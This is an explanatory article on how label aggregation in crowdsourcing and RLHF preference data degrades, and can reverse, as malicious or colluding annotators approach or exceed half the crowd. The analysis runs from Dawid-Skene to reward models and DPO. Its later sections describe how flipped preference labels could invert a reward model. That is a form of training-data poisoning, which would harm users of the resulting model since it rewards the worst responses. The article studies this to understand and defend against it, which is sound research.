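# Accuracy collapse under malicious annotators, in crowd labels and in human feedback data

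## How crowd labels and human preference data are made and combined

Crowd-labeling means having many people, called annotators, attach labels to data, such as the name of the animal in a photograph, and merging their answers into one label per item. Developers of machine-learning systems use crowds because they need more training data than any team of experts could label. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, count roughly 14 million annotations in ImageNet, a photo collection that drove much of the progress in computer vision. About 25,000 workers produced these annotations through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

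Merged answers are usually more accurate than a typical annotator's, but they can fail abruptly. When only a few annotators give wrong answers, on purpose or because they misunderstood the task, nearly all the merged labels stay correct. As the share of such annotators passes about half, nearly all the labels can become wrong.

Developers train language models on labels from similar crowds. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) got about 80 percent of the human judgments used to train an early assistant at the AI company Anthropic from Mechanical Turk. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling firm Scale AI to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.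 It is harder to say whether the accuracy of this data can collapse as it does for crowd labels, and much of the answer depends on how developers collect and combine the labels.

### Several labels per item

In ordinary crowd-labeling, several annotators label each item, and each annotator sees only some of the items. The simplest way to combine their answers is majority vote, which picks the label with the most votes. If every annotator is right 70 percent of the time and they err independently, a majority vote of three annotators is right 78 percent of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right about 90 percent of the time.

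Majority vote counts all annotators equally, though they are rarely equally reliable. A weighted vote gives more weight to the more reliable ones. For a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely beforehand, the best weight for an annotator who is right with probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). This weight is about 2.2 for an annotator who is right 90 percent of the time and 0.4 for one who is right 60 percent of the time, so the first outweighs five of the second kind.

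Nobody knows these accuracies in advance, so in 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed estimating them together with the true labels. Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer for each true label. A simpler version, the one-coin model, replaces the table with a single accuracy per annotator. The estimation alternates between using the current accuracies to work out how probable each label is and using those probabilities to update the accuracies.

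In a small example, Ana, Ben and Carl each label the same ten photographs as cat or dog, and nobody has the true answers. All three agree on one photograph. Ben disagrees with the other two on four, Carl on another four, and Ana on the remaining one. If the majority answer is used as a first guess at the truth, Ana is right on nine photographs, and Ben and Carl on six each.

For the photograph that only Ana called a cat, her answer gives odds of 9 to 1 for cat, assuming cats and dogs are equally common. Ben's and Carl's answers each give odds of 1.5 to 1 for dog. Combined, the three answers give odds of 4 to 1 for cat, so the label changes to cat. Updating the accuracies with the new probabilities keeps Ana at about 90 percent and lowers Ben and Carl to about 52 percent, so Ana's answers count for even more in the next round.

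The procedure uses no known correct answers and infers reliability entirely from who agrees with whom. Its result therefore depends on the starting guess, which in the example was that the majority is usually right, because the alternation is only certain to reach a local optimum, which may not be the best solution overall. It also depends on annotators making their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. Ibrahim and colleagues single out annotators who collude as especially damaging because their mistakes are not independent.

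### Honest, low-effort and malicious annotators

The one-coin model gives a convenient way to sort annotators on questions with two possible answers:

- An honest annotator is right with probability above one half.
- A low-effort annotator is right with probability one half, because the answers have nothing to do with the item. Someone who always picks the response on the left fits this description if the order is random.
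- A malicious annotator is right with probability below one half.

Low-effort annotators dilute a vote, while malicious ones push it toward the wrong answer. The best weight is therefore positive for honest annotators, zero for low-effort ones and negative for malicious ones. An annotator who is right 10 percent of the time is as informative as one who is right 90 percent of the time, if whoever combines the votes knows to reverse the answers.

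Ibrahim and colleagues call people who answer at random spammers, and people who intentionally give wrong answers adversaries. "Malicious" is broader here than "adversary" because it depends on the answers, whatever the motive. Honest confusion can produce the same wrong answers. In the Anthropic project, one version of the interface asked workers to choose the more helpful response, and a very similar version asked for the more harmful one, so that researchers could study how the model misbehaves. A conscientious worker who mixed up the two would have reversed nearly every label.

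### From a choice between two responses to a trained model

The most common way to train a language model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers usually begin with a model that has learned to predict text and to imitate some human-written answers. An annotator then compares two responses to the same prompt, produced by that model or by different models, and picks the better one.

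*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response names Jacob Zuma. The other, which the annotator preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source. The prompt, the two responses and the label marking which is better make up one preference pair.

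The developers next train a reward model on many such pairs. This is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the reward, for any prompt and response. Annotators never supply these numbers, so the training has to infer them from choices. The standard link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

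Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the annotator has a 50 percent chance of choosing either response. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance of choosing A is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95 percent. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so choices between pairs provide information only about differences in reward. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This tends to widen the reward margin, which is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one.

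In the last step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. Annotators usually have no part in this step. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so annotators could not catch any mistakes the reward model had learned from them.

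Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, comparing both probabilities with those from a fixed copy of the original model.

This assumes that one of the two responses is better, which is reasonable for a question about who the president of South Africa is. It is less clear for many other prompts, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, or may favor a response because it is longer or sounds more confident. What counts as a correct label then depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who stand in for the system's designers, those who provide evidence about some fact, and those who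 have their own authority as representatives of the public.

Malicious annotators are easiest to define when annotators act as stand-ins for the designers, because the correct label is the one the designers would have chosen. The definition is hardest to apply when annotators represent the public, since someone with a minority view on a contested question may disagree with most other annotators without being malicious.

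### One label per pair

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) point out in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* that machine learning data is typically labeled repeatedly by different people. Preference data is often an exception. Coyne lists pooling judgments as a step in RLHF that applies only if more than one annotator has judged an output, which was mostly not the case in the two projects described above.

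Ouyang and colleagues write that "most comparisons are only labeled by 1 contractor for cost reasons." To save effort, they asked contractors to rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, so a contractor who ranked them from worst to best would reverse all 36.

Each of Anthropic's comparisons had a single label because it came from a conversation between one worker and the model. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the one with which to continue. Bai and colleagues checked samples of workers' writing but did not screen workers on the quality of their labels. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking, but each worker judged different comparisons. The work was also unevenly divided. When the researchers first reviewed their workforce, about 20 people had produced some 80 percent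 of the data. With such an uneven split, the share of annotators who are malicious can differ widely from the share of labels they supply.

Some public datasets have several annotators per pair. MultiPref has four labels for every comparison, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. HelpSteer2 has three to five, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024).

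| Dataset | Size | Annotators | Labels per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT comparisons | 33,000 prompts | about 40 contractors | one, for most pairs |
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | about 162,000 pairs | workers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork | one |
| MultiPref | about 10,500 pairs | 227 experts and crowdworkers | four |
| HelpSteer2 | about 12,000 pairs | identities not published | three to five |

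Researchers treat the last two as unusual. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tested their method only on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 because very few public datasets offer several labels per pair. In one experiment, *ResponseRank* (2025) kept one of MultiPref's four labels at random and discarded the rest "to simulate typical RLHF data collection." *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) observes that developers commonly reduce several labels to a majority vote before training. A pair on which annotators split three to two then looks the same as a unanimous one. Companies may collect more labels per pair than these documents show.

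When each pair has only one label, mistakes can't be outvoted before training. If annotators are right 70 percent of the time, 30 percent of the pairs enter the training data reversed. A majority vote among nine annotators would have reduced that to about 10 percent. The share of reversed pairs is called the flip rate.

Any pooling happens inside the reward model. Liu and colleagues describe a simple version in which the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, with the same weights for every pair. Suppose 1,000 annotators each label a different pair. In every pair, one response answers the question and the other dodges it, and the two differ in no other way. If 700 annotators choose the response that answers the question, the best-fitting reward difference is about 0.85, which corresponds to a 70 percent preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model then scores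 that response above the other in all 1,000 pairs, including the 300 with reversed labels. In effect, the annotators vote on the feature, even though no two of them saw the same pair.

Real reward models are built on language models that represent a response with hundreds or thousands of numbers (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA), and training normally adjusts the whole network as well as the final weights. Such a model can learn the peculiarities of particular pairs or topics, so it does not necessarily pool preference labels as one large vote would.

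Single labels also make bad annotators harder to find. The Dawid-Skene method relies on several people labeling the same items, which doesn't happen in a dataset with one label per pair. To study disagreement on examples from the Anthropic data, Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 people on a graduate course relabel 720 of its comparisons, with two people labeling each one. HelpSteer2 has several people's labels for the same items but does not identify the annotators, so Huang and colleagues had to use each label's position in the record as a rough substitute for the annotator's identity.

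Some of the methods that Ibrahim and colleagues review train a model and estimate the annotators' accuracies at the same time. In principle, these methods could partly compensate for the lack of overlap by comparing each annotator's labels with what the model has learned from everyone else. The comparison is useful only if the model has learned mostly correct labels.

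## Why crowd-label accuracy collapses when malicious annotators reach about half

Inferring annotators' reliability from their agreement works only while most of that agreement is on the right answers. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi (2018), in *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison*, simulated crowds in which this condition gradually fails. They used five datasets with known answers from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine learning benchmarks. The datasets ranged from 100 iris flowers to 8,124 mushrooms, and every item belonged to one of two classes.

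Each item had 20 labels, one from each of 20 simulated annotators. Each annotator's labels were the correct answers with a share of them reversed. A good annotator was wrong on 0 to 35 percent of the items, a random (low-effort) annotator on 35 to 65 percent, and a malicious annotator on 65 to 100 percent.

Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi then combined the labels with majority vote, the Dawid-Skene method and several related methods that estimate reliability from agreement alone. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, averaged over 50 runs. "Bad" annotators are the random and malicious ones together.

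| Dataset | Items | Majority vote, under 30% bad | Dawid-Skene, under 30% bad | Majority vote, 30–70% bad | Dawid-Skene, 30–70% bad | Majority vote, over 70% bad | Dawid-Skene, over 70% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 99.1 | 100 | 65.9 | 50.0 | 8.9 | 0.02 |
| Chess | 3,196 | 98.2 | 100 | 65.4 | 75.0 | 8.2 | 0.09 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 958 | 98.5 | 100 | 66.5 | 50.0 | 8.1 | 0.45 |
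| Breast Cancer | 569 | 99.8 | 100 | 71.8 | 75.0 | 10.6 | 0.23 |
| Iris | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 69 | 74 | 3 | 1 |

When more than 70 percent of the annotators were bad, Dawid-Skene labeled about 3 of the 3,196 chess positions correctly, compared with about 1,600 expected from random guessing. Reversing every label it produced would have given 99.9 percent accuracy, so the method had used the annotators' labels to separate the two classes almost perfectly but had swapped them.

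In the middle columns, Dawid-Skene's averages are very close to one half or three quarters on all five datasets. This would be expected if nearly every run got almost all labels right or almost all wrong, since the average would then mostly reflect how many runs got them right. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi's own methods, which use a few expert labels, avoided most of the collapse.

A majority of bad annotators can also arise by accident. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi asked six workers on Mechanical Turk to identify the malignant tumors in 100 mammograms, a hard task for untrained people. Two workers were wrong on less than a third of the images, and the other four were wrong on more than 55 percent. Majority vote was right on 55 percent of the images. The methods that estimate reliability without expert labels were right on 6 to 70 percent, with Dawid-Skene at the top of that range. Six workers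 are too few to rank the methods.

### How voting turns a steady decline into a steep drop

The simulations mix random and malicious annotators, so they do not isolate the effect of the malicious ones. A calculation by hand does. The average good annotator in the simulations is right 82.5 percent of the time, and the average malicious one 17.5 percent. If a share f of the crowd is malicious and everyone else is good, a single label is right with probability

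0.825(1 − f) + 0.175f = 0.825 − 0.65f

This accuracy falls linearly from 82.5 percent to 17.5 percent, crossing 50 percent when half the annotators are malicious.

Accuracy falls abruptly because a majority vote amplifies small changes in the accuracy of individual labels. With 8 malicious annotators among 20, the expected number of correct votes is 12 × 0.825 + 8 × 0.175 = 11.3, a little above the 10 that make a tie. The actual number varies from item to item, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the majority is right on 77 percent of items. With 12 malicious annotators, the expected number is 8.7, and the majority is right on only 23 percent. Going from 8 malicious annotators to 12 therefore lowers a single label's accuracy by 13 percentage points and the vote's accuracy by about 55.

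The next table gives the same calculation for other shares of malicious annotators and other numbers of labels per item. The calculation assumes that annotators err independently and that ties are broken at random.

| Malicious share | One label | Vote of 10 | Vote of 20 | Vote of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69.5% | 93% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 63% | 85% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 56.5% | 70% | 77% | 95% |
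| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 43.5% | 30% | 23% | 5% |
| 70% | 37% | 15% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 30.5% | 7% | 2% | under 0.1% |

More labels per item make the drop steeper. Near the halfway point, one more percentage point of malicious annotators lowers the accuracy of a single label by 0.65 points, a vote of 20 labels by about 3 points and a vote of 100 by about 7. The steepness grows with the square root of the number of labels, and with an unlimited number, accuracy falls from 100 percent to zero in a single step. Collecting more labels is the usual remedy for poor quality, but it helps only while the average label is right more often than wrong, and it lowers accuracy past that point.

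Low-effort annotators reduce accuracy much less than malicious ones. If 14 of the 20 annotators guess at random and six are good, the majority is still right on about 82 percent of items. If those 14 are malicious instead, it is right on 7 percent. Random guesses split evenly between the two answers on average, so even a minority of good annotators makes the correct answer more likely to win, and replacing good annotators with guessers can never push accuracy below 50 percent. The milder effect of guessers probably explains why majority vote scored 8 to 11 percent on four of the five datasets in the last band of the simulations, somewhat above what purely malicious replacements would give.

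The drop falls at one half only because the good and malicious annotators in this example mirror each other. In general, if good annotators are right with probability g and malicious ones with probability m, the average label is right exactly half the time when the malicious share is

f* = (g − 1/2) / (g − m)

The reversal threshold is the share of malicious annotators above which the combined labels are more often wrong than right. If good annotators are right 82.5 percent of the time (g = 0.825) and malicious ones 17.5 percent (m = 0.175), the threshold is 50 percent. If the task is so hard that good annotators are right only 70 percent of the time, and malicious ones are always wrong, it falls to 29 percent.

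*Confident in the Crowd* (Burke and Klein, 2021) simulated a crowd of this weaker kind. Its ordinary annotators were right 60 percent of the time on average and its adversaries 15 percent, which puts the reversal threshold for those two groups at about 22 percent. Each annotator's weight was the share of past items on which they had agreed with the crowd's verdict. Without adversaries, this weighting was more accurate than majority vote. Its accuracy fell quickly as adversaries joined, and it dropped below majority vote when they made up around 30 percent of the pool. Once the crowd's verdicts are often wrong, adversaries gain weight by agreeing with them, which makes the next verdicts worse. Two more elaborate methods kept their accuracy until adversaries reached about 35 percent, but they could pay known experts to answer when the crowd's answer was uncertain.

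### Why the labels themselves cannot reveal a reversal

The same feedback explains why Dawid-Skene did so much worse than majority vote in the last band of the simulations. Suppose again that 14 of 20 annotators are malicious. Dawid-Skene typically starts from the majority answers, 93 percent of which are wrong. Measured against those answers, a malicious annotator appears right about 80 percent of the time and a good one appears right about 25 percent of the time. The malicious annotators therefore get positive weights and the good ones negative weights, so every annotator's answer counts, on average, toward the wrong label.

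If the method correctly identified which annotators were good and which were malicious, a weighted vote of these 20 annotators would be right on about 99.95 percent of items. If it mistook every good annotator for a malicious one and vice versa, the vote would be right on about 0.05 percent, close to what Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi found on their two largest datasets.

Further rounds of estimation do not correct the mistake, because the reversed solution fits the labels equally well. In the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Carl, the estimates put Ana's accuracy at about 90 percent and the other two at about 52 percent. The same labels would be equally likely if Ana were right 10 percent of the time, Ben and Carl 48 percent, and every cat were a dog and every dog a cat.

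Karger, Oh and Shah (2013), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, state the general rule for questions with two possible answers, written as +1 and −1. A crowd with accuracies p, labeling items whose true answers are t, produces exactly the same distribution of labels as a crowd with accuracies 1 − p labeling items whose true answers are −t.

Three annotators are enough to show where the ambiguity enters. Give each a reliability score s = 2p − 1, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for a guesser and −1 for someone who is always wrong. If two annotators err independently, they agree on a share (1 + s₁s₂)/2 of the items, so their agreement rate reveals the product of their scores. Suppose annotators A and B agree on 74 percent of items, A and C on 66 percent, and B and C on 62 percent. The products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and

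s_A² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

So A's score is either 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, the three annotators are right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time, and if it is −0.8, they are right 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time. Having them label more of the same items would make the agreement rates more precise, but we still couldn't tell whether A's score is positive or negative.

Deciding between the true answers and their opposites requires an assumption from outside the data. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) gives two conditions under which the labels determine every annotator's reliability. At least three annotators must have nonzero scores, because two annotators' labels determine only the product of their scores, and the whole crowd's scores must sum to more than zero. In the crowd of good and malicious annotators above, the average score is 0.65 − 1.3f, which is positive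 only while f is below one half. When f is higher than that, the second condition fails and the method returns the opposite of the true answers with high confidence.

Karger and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the average annotator is right more than half the time. They add that one could justify it by defining the correct answer as whatever most of the crowd would say. Under that definition, a malicious majority is impossible. The definition may be reasonable when annotators represent the public, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a tumor is malignant.

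Karger and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the average annotator is worse than chance can reverse the output. Information about a few items can also break the tie. The method in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) works without a reliable majority because the person who commissioned the labels also judges some items.

Experiments that stop at one half may make malicious annotators seem less harmful. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) compares Dawid-Skene with models that also estimate how hard each item is. The experiment corrupted all the labels from up to half the annotators, reversing them on two-answer questions and drawing them at random on the rest. Every method handled a few such annotators well, and the methods' advantage over majority vote grew as more were added. The models that estimate difficulty generally did worse than Dawid-Skene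 with few corrupted annotators and better with many. The experiment has no data above one half, so these results don't conflict with a reversal there.

### A separate threshold for finding out who is reliable

Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi credit Karger and colleagues with noting the steep drop in accuracy. But Karger and colleagues found a different abrupt change, which concerns whether the labels overlap enough to show which annotators are reliable, in a crowd whose average member is right more often than wrong.

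In their setting, each item receives l labels and each annotator labels r items, with the assignments made at random. They summarize the crowd's quality in one number, the average of the squared reliability scores:

q = E[(2p − 1)²]

If everyone guesses, q is 0. If 30 percent of annotators are perfect and the rest guess, q is 0.3. If everyone is right 70 percent of the time, q is 0.16.

Their algorithm, like Dawid-Skene, alternates between two estimates. It scores each item by a weighted vote, and then scores each annotator by how well that person's answers match the scores of the items. When it evaluates an annotator's answer on one item, it uses only that person's other items, so that no answer can vouch for itself. The algorithm's behavior changes at

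(l − 1)(r − 1)q² = 1

The left-hand side measures how quickly evidence accumulates. An annotator labels r − 1 other items, and each of those has l − 1 labels from other people, so every round adds evidence from (l − 1)(r − 1) more labels. The informative part of this evidence grows in proportion to the number of labels times q, while the random part grows only with the square root of the number of labels. With each round, the informative part therefore grows faster than the random part if the left-hand side is above 1, and more slowly if it is below 1.

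With five labels per item and 50 items per annotator, (l − 1)(r − 1) is 4 × 49 = 196, so q must exceed 1/√196, or about 0.07. A crowd in which 7 percent are perfect and the rest guess and a crowd in which everybody is right about 63 percent of the time are both almost exactly at this boundary. If annotators label more items each, a weaker crowd is enough. If every item has a single label, l − 1 is zero and no crowd is good enough, however many items each person labels. The minimum overlap a given crowd needs is called the detectability threshold.

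Below this threshold, Karger and colleagues found that their algorithm's errors increased with each round. Stopping after the first round, which gives essentially a majority vote, worked best. They observed similar behavior in other methods, including Dawid-Skene-type methods. In simulations with 1,000 items, q = 0.3 and equal values of l and r, the threshold from the formula is 4.3 labels per item, and the algorithm began to outperform majority vote at five. They also had 28 Mechanical Turk workers judge which of two colors was more similar to a third, on 50 sets of colors. With an estimated q of 0.175, the predicted threshold was about five labels per item, and the algorithm began to outperform majority vote at around eight. The formula was derived for the limit of very many items, so this is a fairly good match for such a small experiment.

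Falling below the detectability threshold is far less harmful than crossing the reversal threshold. Suppose 5 percent of annotators are perfect, the rest guess, and each item has five labels. With 50 items per annotator, this crowd is below the detectability threshold. Majority vote is right on about 55 percent of items, and someone who knew which annotators were perfect could reach 61 percent. Not knowing who they are lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points, but accuracy stays above chance.

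The two thresholds also depend on different properties of the crowd. Squaring the reliability scores removes their sign, so an annotator who is always wrong contributes as much to q as one who is always right. If a crowd consists only of perfect annotators and perfect inverters, who always give the wrong answer, q stays at its maximum of 1 whatever the mix, while accuracy can range from 100 percent to zero.

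In the simulations of Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi, good and malicious annotators have the same average squared score, 0.46, so swapping one for the other leaves q unchanged. Twenty simulated annotators each labeled every item, which makes (l − 1)(r − 1)q² about 13,000 for the chess dataset and about 400 for the 100 irises. These values are only a rough guide, because Karger and colleagues derived their formula for crowds in which each annotator sees a small part of the data, but they are hundreds or thousands of times above the threshold. Reliability was therefore easy to infer, except for its sign, so the steep drop must have been the reversal at half.

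Collecting more labels per item, or more items per annotator, can lift a dataset over the detectability threshold, but it makes a reversal more complete rather than correcting it.

Abrupt changes also occur near the limits of detectability. In *Dense Limit of the Dawid-Skene Model for Crowdsourcing*, Schmidt and Zdeborová (2018) analyzed very large crowds in which each annotator labels a fixed fraction of the items and is only slightly more or less accurate than guessing. In the simplest version, most annotators guess, and the informative ones are split evenly between leaning toward the right answer and leaning toward the wrong one.

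As labels get noisier, the best achievable accuracy falls gradually to chance if enough annotators are informative, but drops suddenly if very few are. The shift from a gradual to a sudden drop occurs when about 5 percent of annotators are informative in a dataset with four annotators per item, and about 8 percent in one with four items per annotator. Near the sudden drop is a range of noise levels that Schmidt and Zdeborová call the hard phase, where the labels contain enough information to recover many of the true answers but the efficient algorithm they studied does no better than guessing. They also saw a sudden drop in simulations with sparser labels, using 10,000 annotators and 10,000 items, when 1 percent of the annotators were informative.

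These jumps happen when too few annotators are informative, and malicious annotators count as informative. In the evenly divided crowd, even a perfect analysis could at best narrow the answers to two possibilities, the correct set of labels and its exact reverse, for the reason Karger and colleagues give. When one leaning was more common than the other, the hard phase shrank and in some cases vanished.

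### What changes when annotators collude

All the calculations so far assume independent mistakes. When annotators collude, their agreement can pass for accuracy. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, start from a formula for how often two annotators agree when their error rates are ε₁ and ε₂:

P(agree) = 1 − ε₁ − ε₂ + 2ε₁ε₂ + 2c

The last term, c, is the covariance of their errors, which measures how much they tend to be wrong on the same items. It is zero for independent annotators. Suppose two people flip one coin for each item and both report the result. Each is wrong half the time, c is 0.25, and they agree on every item. If a method assumes c is zero, perfect agreement can only mean that both are always right or both are always wrong.

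Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, added artificial workers to four real crowd-labeled datasets until they supplied half of all the labels. When the added workers answered at random and separately, Dawid-Skene and GLAD, a related method that also estimates how hard each item is, withstood them. When the added workers all gave the same random answer to each item, the accuracy of both methods fell sharply, as did that of majority vote. On a two-answer question, each of these colluders is right half the time, so by accuracy alone they would count as low-effort annotators who deserve no weight. The two methods gave them weight anyway because they agreed with each other. Giving less weight to annotators who had answered unusually many items reduced the damage, because the added workers had answered every item.

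This kind of collusion lowers accuracy toward chance because the shared answer is right on half the items. Colluders who know the correct answers can lower it further by agreeing on wrong ones.

Kleindessner and Awasthi show that an algorithm can cope with almost half the crowd behaving in any way, including colluding perfectly. At least n/2 + 2 of the n annotators must be honest, have error rates below one half, and make mistakes independently of everyone else. In a crowd of 100, this means at least 52 honest annotators and up to 48 arbitrary ones. Nobody has to identify the honest annotators in advance. The algorithm looks for a set of more than half the annotators whose agreement rates are consistent with independent errors, and under these conditions only one set of error rates fits.

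When exactly half the crowd is honest, agreement rates may not be enough to identify the honest half. Kleindessner and Awasthi construct agreement rates that have two explanations. In one, the first half of the annotators are accurate and independent, and the other half are error-prone and have correlated errors. In the other, the two halves swap roles. Assuming that people are better than chance does not decide between them, because every annotator has an error rate below one half in both explanations. This ambiguity therefore differs from the mirror image described earlier, although both begin at one half.

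The guarantee requires accurate agreement rates, which take many shared items to estimate. The bound on the error in an annotator's estimated accuracy is proportional to the fourth root of the error in the agreement rates, and that error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of shared items. Halving the bound therefore takes 256 times as many shared items. Real performance may well be better than the bound, but the proof guarantees little for small datasets.

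Most crowds are also too sparse for it, since two annotators picked at random may have no items in common. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, studied this case. Their algorithm estimates each annotator's reliability from that person's agreement with others, and at every step it discards the most extreme of these estimates, since an adversary's influence is greatest there. When only a random selection of pairs of annotators can be compared, the share of adversaries that their theory lets the algorithm tolerate is roughly

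1 / (2 log log n)

for n annotators, using natural logarithms. This falls as the crowd grows, but extremely slowly. It is about 26 percent for 1,000 annotators and still 16 percent for 10 billion, more than the population of the world. The formula describes very large crowds, so the value for 1,000 is only indicative. It does suggest that sparse labeling roughly halves the share of colluders against which a crowd has a guarantee.

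In practice the algorithm did better than this. Ma and Olshevsky corrupted randomly chosen workers in 17 real datasets and compared their algorithm with a dozen others, including majority vote and Dawid-Skene-type methods. Their algorithm was the most accurate on 16 of the datasets, and on several of the larger ones it was the only method that could handle around half the workers being corrupted. Without added adversaries, other methods beat it on some datasets.

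In Ma and Olshevsky's tests on artificial data, the most damaging adversaries answered correctly some of the time, but less than half, coordinated closely with one another, and held central positions among the annotators being compared. The algorithm came first on every real dataset except a collection of judgments about surprise. Ma and Olshevsky attribute this exception to the dataset's ordinary workers, who did not appear reliable either.

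## The case that human feedback data would collapse in the same way

An annotator labels a preference pair by choosing one of two responses, so whatever makes other two-answer labels reversible should apply to preference labels too. On this view, a reward model would rank responses well while most of its labels were correct, but backwards soon after most of them became wrong.

The argument is unusually strong for reward models because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. If a reward function r fits one set of labels, −r fits the reversed set equally well. A reward model's last layer computes a weighted sum, so changing the sign of its weights turns a network that computes r into one that computes −r. The architecture therefore doesn't favor the right direction. If a developer accidentally swapped the preferred and rejected responses throughout a dataset,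 training would go as smoothly as usual, and the resulting model would give the worst responses the highest rewards.

The same reasoning applies when only some labels are reversed. A dataset with 70 percent of its labels reversed at random is statistically the same as a dataset of the opposite preferences with 30 percent reversed. If a reward model ranks 90 percent of new pairs correctly after training with 30 percent of labels reversed, it should rank 10 percent correctly after training with 70 percent reversed. With DPO, the preferences that best fit the labels also reverse, although the two training runs may not mirror each other exactly.

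### How random flips weaken the signal

Suppose honest annotators prefer response A with probability p, and chance then reverses each label with probability e, the flip rate. A label in favor of A is either an intact choice of A or a reversed choice of B, so

P(label favors A) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

P(label favors A) − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

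If a fraction e of the labels is flipped, the margin by which they favor the better response is multiplied by 1 − 2e. At a flip rate of 30 percent, a 75 percent preference for the better response falls to 60 percent. At a flip rate of 50 percent, the labels favor neither response, and above that they favor the worse one.

A smaller lean takes more data to measure. The random error in an estimated percentage falls with the square root of the number of labels, so equal precision requires about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. The table shows this factor and the effect of flips on a pair whose true reward margin is 3. The fitted margin is what a Bradley-Terry model would learn from unlimited data if it did not account for flips.

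| Flip rate | Labels favoring the better response | Fitted reward margin | Labels needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 3.0 | 1× |
| 10% | 86% | 1.8 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 77% | 1.2 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 68% | 0.76 | 6× |
| 40% | 59% | 0.37 | 25× |
| 45% | 55% | 0.18 | 100× |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no amount is enough |
| 60% | 41% | −0.37 | 25×, for the reversed ranking |

The last column applies to pairs on which honest annotators are closely divided. The factor is larger for pairs on which they mostly agree, because flips add noise to nearly unanimous answers. If honest annotators agree 95 percent of the time, for example, the factor is about 29 at a flip rate of 30 percent. These pairs matter less, since a few labels are usually enough to show which response is better.

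A flip rate below one half shrinks the margins between responses but preserves their order, given enough data. Majority voting follows the same pattern, with accuracy falling in a single step when the number of votes is unlimited.

Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, proved that the same factor governs the harder problem of finding the K best items among n. In their model, each comparison comes from an honest voter with probability η and otherwise from an adversary, who has the honest voter's chances of choosing each item in reverse. If η is known, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to

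n log n / ((2η − 1)² Δ²)

where Δ measures the quality gap between the last item that belongs in the top K and the first that does not. Up to a constant, no method can manage with fewer. Because the adversaries' share plays the part of the flip rate, 2η − 1 is the same as 1 − 2e. Simulations with η close to one half followed the predicted curve almost perfectly.

Many more comparisons may be needed when η is unknown. Suh and colleagues propose a method for this case, but its guarantee requires a number of comparisons that scales with 1/(2η − 1)⁴. With 40 percent adversaries, that raises the factor from 25 to 625. They left open whether a better method could avoid this increase.

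As in crowd-labeling, low-effort annotators do far less damage than malicious ones, because a share g of guesses causes a flip rate of only g/2. Suh and colleagues reach the same conclusion for ranking, where the number of comparisons needed grows only as 1/η² if the dishonest voters answer at random. A ranking needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons when 40 percent of voters guess, and 25 times as many when 40 percent are adversaries. Guessers would have to supply 90 percent of the labels to raise the requirement a hundredfold.

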